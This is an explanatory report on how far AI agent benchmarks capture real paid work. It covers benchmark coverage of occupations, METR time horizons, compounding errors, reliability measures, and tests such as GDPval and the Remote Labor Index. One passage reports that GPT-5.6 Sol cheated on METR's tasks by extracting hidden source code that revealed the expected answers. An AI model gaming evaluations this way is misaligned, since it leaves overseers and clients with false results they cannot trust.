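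The sorting is a matter of judgement, and someone else might place three or four tasks differently. The number of tasks in a row is also a poor guide to how much of the day they take up. Of the secretaries surveyed, 93% used the telephone daily, 79% had face-to-face discussions daily, and 87% described their contact with others as constant. The tasks in the first row may therefore take up much less than 11/30 of their time.

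The better-paid job of executive secretary includes more of the tasks that benchmarks miss. O*NET OnLine's *Executive Secretaries and Executive Administrative Assistants* lists 502,800 workers and a median wage of $74,260. Like other secretaries, these workers keep calendars and write letters, but some also meet people on an executive's behalf, explain company policies to employees, and review how the office works to find improvements.

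### Where agent benchmarks are concentrated

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, did this kind of sorting for the whole American labour market. They collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. Each benchmark has an agent work step by step in an interactive environment, and at least some of its tasks resemble paid work. Many tasks were nearly the same, so the team drew small batches from the larger benchmarks until further batches added few new kinds of work. This left 10,288 tasks.

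The team then built two classifications from the government database. One sorts occupations into 23 job families, and the other contains the 41 general activities, which the team calls skills. GPT-5 read each benchmark task and picked every matching entry. One task could match several job families, and the sample produced 19,179 job-family matches. Human annotators agreed with the model's choices about 90% of the time. The team then compared the matches with official figures on employment and pay.

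The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* gives the counts from the study's charts. Computing and mathematics, which employs 5.2 million people, had 8,622 matches, or 45% of the total. Office and administrative support, the largest job family, employs 18.2 million. The headline's claim that benchmarks ignore 92% of the labour market is an exaggeration, because more than half of the matches were outside computing and mathematics.

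Wang and colleagues put computing and mathematics at 7.6% of employment. If that share is 5.2 million people, the workforce is only about 68 million, less than half the American total. The percentage and the count must therefore be measured on different bases. The 5.2 million would be about 3% of all American workers, so the mismatch may be even larger than the study suggests.

Much of the neglected work is done on computers. A language model labelled each occupation's tasks as digital or physical. By its labels, 88% of management work is digital, yet management received 1.4% of the matches. Legal work is 70% digital and received 0.3%, while architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and received 0.7%. Management also accounts for a larger share of pay than any other occupational family.

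The matches were spread just as unevenly across skills. "Working with Computers" had 6,840 matches. That skill and "Getting Information" together make up about 5.5% of employment when each occupation's workers are weighted by how much the skills matter to their job. Several skills, including guiding and motivating subordinates, had no matches.

The researchers think benchmarks favor programming because its tasks are easy to describe in writing and easy to check, and a benchmark needs both. They also note that software can do work in many other fields, so progress in programming may help there too. They left out tests without an interactive environment, such as written legal exams, so some neglected fields have more tests than the counts show. Two tests of professional work, GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, use tasks chosen by occupation.

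Benchmarks also simplify the work they do include. Of the sampled tasks, 27.0% needed only one skill, and 8.5% drew on more than three job families. Wang and colleagues split agents' work into steps and found that success rates fell sharply as the number of steps rose, even in software engineering. Agents did best on self-contained work and struggled to find information and to coordinate with others, even on fairly simple tasks.

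### Coverage

Wang and colleagues define a benchmark's coverage as the share of entries in a classification that at least one of its tasks matches. By this measure, all 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the occupational classification and 85.4% of the skills classification. GDPval covers 47.8% of occupations and 58.5% of skills with 220 tasks. SWE-bench, the large programming benchmark from which OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, covers 13.0% and 17.1% with 2,294 tasks. Coverage shows how varied a benchmark is, but it counts an entry with one matching task the same as an entry with thousands.

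For a forecast, it makes more sense to weight each kind of work by how much of it there is:

coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here wᵢ is the share of paid hours, or of wages, that goes to group i, and cᵢ is 1 if the benchmark represents that group and 0 if it doesn't. If sᵢ is the AI's success rate in group i, its success rate across all the work is

overall success = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose there are four groups of work, with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the hours, and an AI system succeeds at 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0 of the tasks in them:

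0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.57

A benchmark drawn only from the first group has a coverage of 40% and gives a success rate of 0.9, which is correct for that group but far too high for the whole. Using only the second group would give 0.3, which is far too low.

Someone who knows only that the system's success rate is 0.9 on tested work, and that this work makes up 40% of hours, can still put limits on its overall success rate. The tested work contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The other 60% of hours adds between 0 and 0.6, so the overall rate lies between 0.36 and 0.96. A forecaster who applies the 0.9 to all work assumes that untested work is as easy for AI as tested work, and one who assumes AI can do none of the untested work gets the lowest figure. Adding the second group to the benchmark would narrow the range to between 0.45 and 0.75.

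Poor coverage can also hide progress. If success in the second group doubled to 0.6, overall success would rise from 0.57 to 0.66, but the score on the first benchmark wouldn't change.

A benchmark can also include every group but in the wrong proportions. Suppose agents succeed at 90% of computing tasks and 40% of all others. If 45% of a benchmark's tasks came from computing, the same share as in the matches Wang and colleagues counted, agents would score about 63%. If computing made up 7.6% of the tasks, its share of employment in the study, they would score about 44%.

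Weighting tasks by wages can also give a different answer from weighting them by hours. If the first group in the earlier example paid three times as much per hour as the others, it would account for two-thirds of wages, and overall success weighted by wages would be 0.72. A government worried about unemployment might prefer hours, and an investor might prefer wages.

Nobody has exact weights for the tasks. O*NET rates tasks by importance, relevance and frequency, and official statistics report the number of workers in each occupation and their pay, but neither gives the hours people spend on each task. A figure of 0.57 also doesn't mean that AI could take over 57% of jobs, since one task it can't do may block the rest of a job.

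### What benchmarks usually leave out

Where the true figure lies between the limits depends on what the untested work is like. Much of it begins with an unclear goal. A benchmark task has to be clear enough to mark, but a manager may ask for "something on the Leeds office by Thursday" and expect the assistant to find out what would be useful. In the government survey, 60% of secretaries said they had a lot of freedom to decide their own tasks, priorities and goals.

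Work also involves people who have their own aims and moods. A secretary may have to calm an angry visitor or persuade a busy colleague to hand over figures. More than a third of those surveyed dealt with conflict at least once a month. Simulated customers capture some of this, but they have no memory of how the assistant treated them last time.

Some of the knowledge a job requires exists only inside one firm. An experienced assistant knows which supplier delivers late, who really approves expenses and how the director likes the minutes written. Benchmark designers can include company documents in a test, but much of this knowledge isn't written down.

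Someone also has to answer for the result. If the payroll is wrong, an employee has to admit the mistake and correct it, and may lose their job. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists responsibility, judgement and setting direction among the things people will bring to work as AI improves. The need for a responsible person may have more to do with law and custom than with what AI is able to do. Managers already answer for the work of junior staff and could do the same for an agent's work, but the cost of using the agent would then include the manager's time.

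Physical work is the largest omission from benchmarks for many occupations. Even secretarial work includes physical tasks, such as handing out supplies and showing visitors in. Wang and colleagues added two benchmarks of physical tasks to their collection and still thought physical work was poorly represented. Many robotics tests cover single movements such as grasping, and those with written instructions are often as simple as "pick up trash".

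A task's absence from benchmarks doesn't mean AI fails at it. Designers leave out tasks with unclear goals because they are hard to grade, and a model might do them quite well. Until someone tests the missing tasks, low coverage is a reason to be less certain both that AI can do them and that it can't.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the most important omission is learning on the job. New employees are often not very useful at first. They become valuable because they build up context, study their own failures and make many small improvements. He argues that language models don't improve in this way, so their users are stuck with the abilities the models come with.

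Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to use models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. These are short language tasks that ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models 5 out of 10 at them. Within a session, a model could learn from his corrections and begin to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Saving a written summary helped less than he hoped. Claude Code, for example, would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary omitted the reason for it.

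He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they became.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who thought companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years even if progress stalled. Progress continued, so neither prediction can be tested. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person, in any white-collar work, by 2032. He expected enormous effects after that, because copies of one model could pool what they learned in thousands of jobs.

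The result from Hendrycks and colleagues fits Patel's argument, since GPT-5's only zero was for storing new memories. Patel's evidence comes from one person's work on a podcast, but the ability test showed the same gap using a different method.

Two replies below the essay agree with much of it. One is from a writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. He thinks the gap will close sooner, and put the chance that AI will be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028 at 50%. He expects AI to speed up AI research first, so that problems that look years from a solution are solved within months. He also describes a cruder route, in which developers retrain a model on what happened at work, first every week and later every day.

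The writer of the other reply, like Patel, expects drastic change around 2032, but sees the gap as a difference of degree. People learn at work largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and developers already train models similarly, with rewards. Models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. The writer also argues that something else limits models on most useful tasks. Agents at the time couldn't match a programmer who had three hours for a task, and three hours is too short for learning on the job to matter much.

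Fable 5 failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in 2026, although each was a single piece of work with a written brief and none required months with the same client. The professionals who did these projects had years of practice, but that practice gave them general skill, which a developer can try to build into a model beforehand.

Developers pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But the training could pay for itself well before models learn on the job, because a developer can sell a model's Excel skills to offices everywhere. The argument is much stronger for knowledge that exists in only one firm, because no developer can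 train a model on it beforehand.

Setting up an AI tool can sometimes take the place of learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who responded to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, finds that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem stays solved. This suits tasks that repeat in the same form, such as reformatting a weekly report. It helps less when an employer's needs keep changing.

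By December 2025, Patel expected continual learning to develop gradually. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he predicted that developers would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. A benchmark made of separate tasks can't measure this progress. Measuring it would require having an agent work for one employer for months and recording whether its tenth report needs fewer corrections than its first.

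## From single tasks to whole jobs

A job that lasts for months is hard to test, but even an afternoon's work usually consists of steps that depend on one another. A secretary arranging a business trip finds out the dates, books the flights, reserves a hotel near the meeting and puts everything in the calendar. If the dates are wrong, the rest is wasted. An agent can be good at each step and still often get the trip wrong.

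If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A rise in an agent's success rate from 95% to 99% would look minor on a test of single steps, but it more than doubles the share of 20-step jobs the agent finishes. A forecaster who sees 95% on single steps may think the agent is ready for the whole job, when it would fail nearly two times in three. Seeing it fail most 20-step jobs could lead another forecaster to dismiss it, even though a few more percentage points per step would let it finish most of them. Those points may be hard to gain.

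### Clustered errors and repairs

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but errors at work tend to cluster. An agent that misreads the brief will probably go wrong at several steps, and one that understands it may get everything right. If all the errors fell in the same 5% of attempts, an agent with 95% success per step would finish the chain 95% of the time. If every attempt contained exactly one error, it would never finish. The 36% for independent errors lies between these limits.

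Agents can also catch their own mistakes. An agent that detects half its errors and retries each of those steps once, with the same 95% chance of success, completes 59% of the 20-step jobs. If it detects 80% of its errors, it completes 79%. Both figures assume that the agent can undo its errors, which it can't do after emailing the wrong client, and that it never mistakes a correct step for an error.

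AI models have become better at recovering from their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined samples of failed attempts by two OpenAI models. In 12 of 31 attempts, GPT-4 failed by repeating an action that didn't work, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The counts aren't quite comparable, because o1 could do more of the tasks and so failed on harder ones.

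### METR's time horizon

The same study introduced METR's time horizon. The team gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software. In one of the shortest, the solver picks out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. In a much longer one, the solver makes a trading program run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the team took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its results:

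P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h and β are the values that best fit the curve to a particular agent. When t equals h, the curve gives a 50% chance of success, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

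A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who ran it again after a failure would gain something only on the tasks with mixed results.

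### Why the 50% and 80% figures differ so much

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is almost 11 times the second, so β must be about 0.58, which makes the curve very shallow. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 79% chance of success on half-hour tasks and still a 43% chance on eight-hour ones.

The curve is shallow partly because the time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for AI. An agent fails some short tasks and easily completes some long ones. If human time determined difficulty exactly, success would drop sharply at the agent's limit and the two horizons would be close together.

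*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises another possibility, that success rates fall exponentially with task length. That would happen if every extra minute of a task carried the same risk of a fatal error, as in the chain of independent steps. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The actual figure is 27 minutes, which suggests a mixture of tasks that suit the agent and tasks that don't. A forecaster therefore shouldn't estimate an agent's chances on a month-long project by compounding a fixed risk per hour.

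The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also depends on how the curve is fitted. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper, which nearly doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours.

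For forecasts of paid work, the 80% figure is often more useful than the 50% figure, and the two can change by very different amounts. GPT-5, released about three months before Opus 4.5, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Between the two models, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. METR reads both figures off one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so better results on long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% figure. The small rise therefore doesn't prove that dependability stood still.

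An 80% success rate is too low for some work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are costly or hard to spot. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty, but its whole set has 228 tasks.

### What an hour means

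METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a capable outsider who has never seen the project. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, an eight-hour task would take an experienced insider between 27 minutes and an hour and a half. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of an established employee's work.

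The figures also apply mainly to software. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a mouse. A model with a software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have a horizon of roughly 3 to 7 minutes on those tasks. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those in a changing environment, though they were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

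*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI models. The two statisticians found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and then get steadily harder. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also note that for 29% of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate because METR had no usable timings.

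### Where the measurement stands

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, using the larger set of tasks it introduced in January. The best models then became too capable for these tasks to measure precisely. Even for Opus 4.5, the margin of error was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and since May 2026 METR has warned that any figure above 16 hours on this set is unreliable.

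GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made its time horizon even harder to measure. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these estimates reliable. A client can't use a faked result, so 11.3 hours is closest to what a client would experience, but it may understate what Sol could have done without cheating.

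In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America and Faisal both relay other outlets' accounts, so their exact figures need some caution.

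If this pace holds, models will reach tasks of 167 hours, a month's work at 40 hours a week, around the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend in 2025 and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. So far, anyone who dismissed that projection as too fast has been wrong.

But the gains were on tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

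Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are growing much more slowly on real work than on tests. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks, where the 80% horizon grew far less between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, data on work that people wanted done are better evidence about jobs than a trend extrapolated from test results.

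### Finished work and partial credit

An agent can earn many of the marks on a long task without producing anything the client can use. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that measures both partial progress and full completion. The median task takes a human about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expenses claim, which requires it to read the instructions, match receipts to bank records, find an employee's details in an old report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the average share of marks earned, and the binary score is the share of tasks with full marks.

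Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%. It scored 83.5% on the older OSWorld-Verified, where tasks are short and rarely involve more than two applications. On the tasks it did not complete, Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the marks.

Partial scores can even put models in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer of the tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). OpenAI later reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's offline set. That score doesn't show a rise from 54.8%, because the tasks are different, and it doesn't mean that Astra completes nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

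The two scores for Opus 4.8 also show that real errors are far from independent. If they were independent, an agent would have to pass each of the 27 checkpoints about 94% of the time to complete a fifth of the tasks. Opus 4.8 earned little more than half the marks, so it must have done some tasks perfectly and others badly.

The models did worse on longer tasks here. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, while no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. This pattern may not hold for other work, because each group must contain few tasks and success doesn't fall with project length on the Remote Labor Index.

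The agents on OSWorld 2.0 could click, type and write code well enough. They failed because they forgot requirements, missed messages, guessed instead of asking, and didn't check their work. Less than 7% of their activity was recovering from errors and repairing them. The repair arithmetic suggests that an agent that checked more could finish many more tasks without getting better at individual steps. More computing alone is an expensive way to finish more tasks. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task, and someone would still have to check which tasks it had completed.

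### Success on every attempt

A company that uses an agent for customer service needs it to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of this called pass^k, which *CAST* (2026) defines as the probability that k separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded at less than half of the benchmark's tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 62.5% on questions about spreadsheets and reports is the same kind of figure, because it counts only the questions the model got right in all five attempts.

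Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. If one agent always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, its pass^8 is 60%. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass^8 is under 2%. A company could give the first agent the tasks it always gets right, but could use the second only where its work is easy to check.

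In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 for several kinds of dependability. The agents did 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after 24 others were excluded because they contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made the tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

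The models became much more accurate over the two years, but their overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models still performed well when a tool failed, but many did worse when a task was reworded without changing its meaning. The newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, though, it was not noticeably better than older models' confidence at indicating which answers were wrong, which is what a reviewer most needs to know.

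One part of the reliability score, consistency, is easy to misread. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts on which an agent completes a task. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36. A model that goes from always failing a task to usually completing it can therefore score lower on consistency while becoming far more useful. The researchers deliberately kept the measure separate from ability, so pass^k is a better measure for an employer who wants dependable success. The newest models in the study also predate GPT-6 Astra.

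### Bottlenecks

Even a perfectly dependable agent may do only part of a job. If AI instantly does tasks that took a share s of a worker's time, the worker can get through at most 1/(1 − s) times as much work. The limit is 2 when AI does half the work, 5 when it does 80% and 20 when it does 95%. If AI does 80% of the work but checking it takes a quarter of the time the worker used to spend doing it, the limit falls from 5 to 2.5.

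The formula counts time but not quality. The economist Michael Kremer dealt with quality in a 1993 model named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks, so one task done very badly ruins an otherwise excellent product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, thinks most real production works this way. For example, a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe can still ruin the dish.

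*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. The worker has a fixed number of hours and can use the time saved to do the remaining tasks better.

A consultant writes one report a week. She spends eight hours on each of five tasks: interviewing the client, collecting data, analysing it, writing, and presenting the results. The quality of a task is 1 − 0.8/h, where h is the hours she spends on it, so each has a quality of 0.9. The report's quality is the product of the five, 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If a flawless report is worth $10,000, hers is worth about $5,900.

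AI then takes over the data, analysis and writing, also at a quality of 0.9 and at no cost. The consultant now has 20 hours for each of the other two tasks, which raises their quality to 0.96. The report's quality becomes 0.9³ × 0.96², or 0.67, and its value about $6,700. AI does three-fifths of her old work, but her week is now more valuable, and the report still can't be produced without her. The report would be better than before even if the AI were slightly worse than she was at its three tasks, as long as its quality stayed above about 0.86.

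Later the AI learns to interview clients and present results, again at 0.9. The firm can now get a $5,900 report without the consultant. Employing her adds only about $800 a week, so she loses her job unless she accepts very low pay. An estimate based on the share of tasks AI can do would have put 60% of her job at risk after the first change, when her position was at its strongest.

Gans and Goldfarb argue more generally that such estimates overstate job losses when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. They also show that firms may have to automate several tasks together to gain anything, so adoption can come in jumps even if AI improves smoothly. Slow change in employment as AI takes over more tasks is therefore weak evidence that the change will stay slow.

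But jobs can also disappear before AI can do all the tasks. The consultant could use the 24 hours she saves to write more reports at the old quality, for a total of 2.5 a week. The firm can sell the extra reports if it has enough clients, but if demand is fixed, it needs only two consultants where it used to need five. In some jobs, the tasks also hardly affect one another. A secretary's badly designed flyer doesn't spoil the minutes, so AI could take over one of those tasks without the other becoming a bottleneck.

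### Redesigning jobs and reviewing the work

All of this assumes that jobs stay as they are, but firms can rearrange them around what AI does well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps that firms group into tasks and jobs. People can do a step by hand or with AI's help, or AI can do several steps in a row, called a chain, without anyone intervening. A chain of six steps may need one check at the end, whereas six AI steps scattered among human ones may need six checks. It can therefore make sense to give AI a step that a person would do better, if that keeps a chain unbroken.

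Demirer and colleagues' data support this, since the steps AI carries out tend to be next to each other, and AI does less of a job when the steps suited to it are scattered. A firm that moves those steps together, and perhaps gives the others to a different employee, could automate more with the same AI. This is a reason not to conclude too much from an agent's failure at a whole job as it exists today. The firm would still have to pay for the reorganisation, and their model doesn't predict how soon it would reorganise.

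Human review can also recover much of the value. Suppose an agent doing a 20-step job succeeds 99% of the time at 16 of the steps but only 80% of the time at the other four. It averages about 95% per step and, if errors are independent, completes the job 35% of the time. If a person checks the four weak steps and brings them up to 99%, the completion rate rises to 82%, with only a fifth of the steps reviewed. A reviewer who doesn't know which steps are weak and picks four at random raises it to only about 42%. Models still struggle to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which makes it harder to direct review to the weak steps.

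Rabanser and colleagues think programmers adopted AI assistants so widely, despite the assistants' mistakes, because people review the output. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a good assistant, but it shouldn't issue refunds unsupervised. The amount of review doesn't fall in proportion to the agent's improvement. METR points out that if a better agent needs help half as often, it will probably need it with more complicated problems, which take a person longer to sort out.

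## Tests built from paid work

Researchers can give an agent a complete piece of paid work and judge the result, instead of estimating from single steps whether it could do the job. Four large tests do this, using tasks from people who do the work for a living.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, modelled on professionals' own work | 240, mostly finished freelance jobs | 480, set inside simulated projects | 1,490, mostly from experts' past projects |
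| Human time | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Under 2 hours on average | Often days or weeks |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators | A language model with a checklist | Mostly ordinary programs |
| Success | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good, and acceptable to a client | Every item on the checklist | Full marks |
| First top score | 47.6% (2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 24.0% (January 2026) | 24.0% (2026) |
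| Later top score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | |

None of these scores is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as a leader in professional work, so current systems may do better.

Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, compared three tests in February 2026. The top scores then were about 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. A forecaster who had read about only one of these tests could have concluded that AI was nearly ready to take over office work or that it was close to useless, depending on the test.

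### GDPval

OpenAI designed *GDPval* to represent a wide range of office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then picked the mainly digital occupations within them that had the largest total pay. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation.

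In one task, the agent does the work of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to prepare a quote for a client. It gets the client's request and a price list, looks up the health standards that the quote must meet, and produces a spreadsheet. An expert in the same occupation then compares the agent's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. One comparison takes over an hour.

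The experts could sometimes guess which model had produced the work anyway, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons, which isn't surprising when style and layout count as well as correctness.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the first round, mainly because its documents looked good, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 often lost because of formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check its work more thoroughly, partly by looking at images of the finished pages. The black squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points without any change to the model.

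By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, so it beat the professional more than twice as often as it lost. But a comparison shows only which piece of work is better, and some of the model's work may have beaten a professional's mediocre effort. A manager therefore couldn't necessarily have sent out 74% of it unchanged.

GDPval leaves out tasks that involve confidential data, a firm's own software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. Its prompts also include the full context, and the models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less of it.

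### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought most of their tasks from 358 freelancers they recruited on Upwork. They paid an average of $41 for a sample of past work, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. They collected 550 projects this way and were left with 240 after adding a few from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones.

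The tasks are realistic, since a client had already paid for most of them, but the selection wasn't neutral because evaluators had to be able to see or hear the result in a web browser. That ruled out work such as back-end programming. The remaining tasks cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include a lot of design, video, audio and 3D modelling. One project, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of their features, took the freelancer 60 hours. The median project took 11.5 hours, and the average was 29.

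Three evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets better and the decisions get harder.

Manus, the first agent to lead the benchmark, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six cost $1,720 in total, which was 1.2% of the $143,991 cost of all the projects, so weighting by price would have roughly halved its score. The agents' few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts. About 46% of the agents' submissions had quality problems, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes.

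### APEX-Agents

Mercor, which runs a marketplace for professional talent, built its test around the clutter of files that a real project accumulates. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers spent 5 to 10 days acting out an assignment, with one of them playing the client. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides. Mercor kept everything, and the 33 resulting "worlds" contain an average of 166 files each.

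The professionals then wrote tasks for an agent to do inside these worlds, where it has no web access. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The division is trivial, but the agent first has to find the right valuation model and set of accounts. About 88% of the tasks require a written answer like this one rather than a file.

Each task has between one and ten criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, marks the results. It agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 judgements, probably because the criteria are short statements that are plainly true or false. Gemini 3 Flash also had the best score, 24.0%, but Vidgen and colleagues found no sign that it favoured itself when marking. GPT-5.2 scored one point lower, which is not a statistically significant difference.

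The agents were inconsistent. Given eight attempts at each task, GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once, but no agent solved more than 13.4% of them all eight times.

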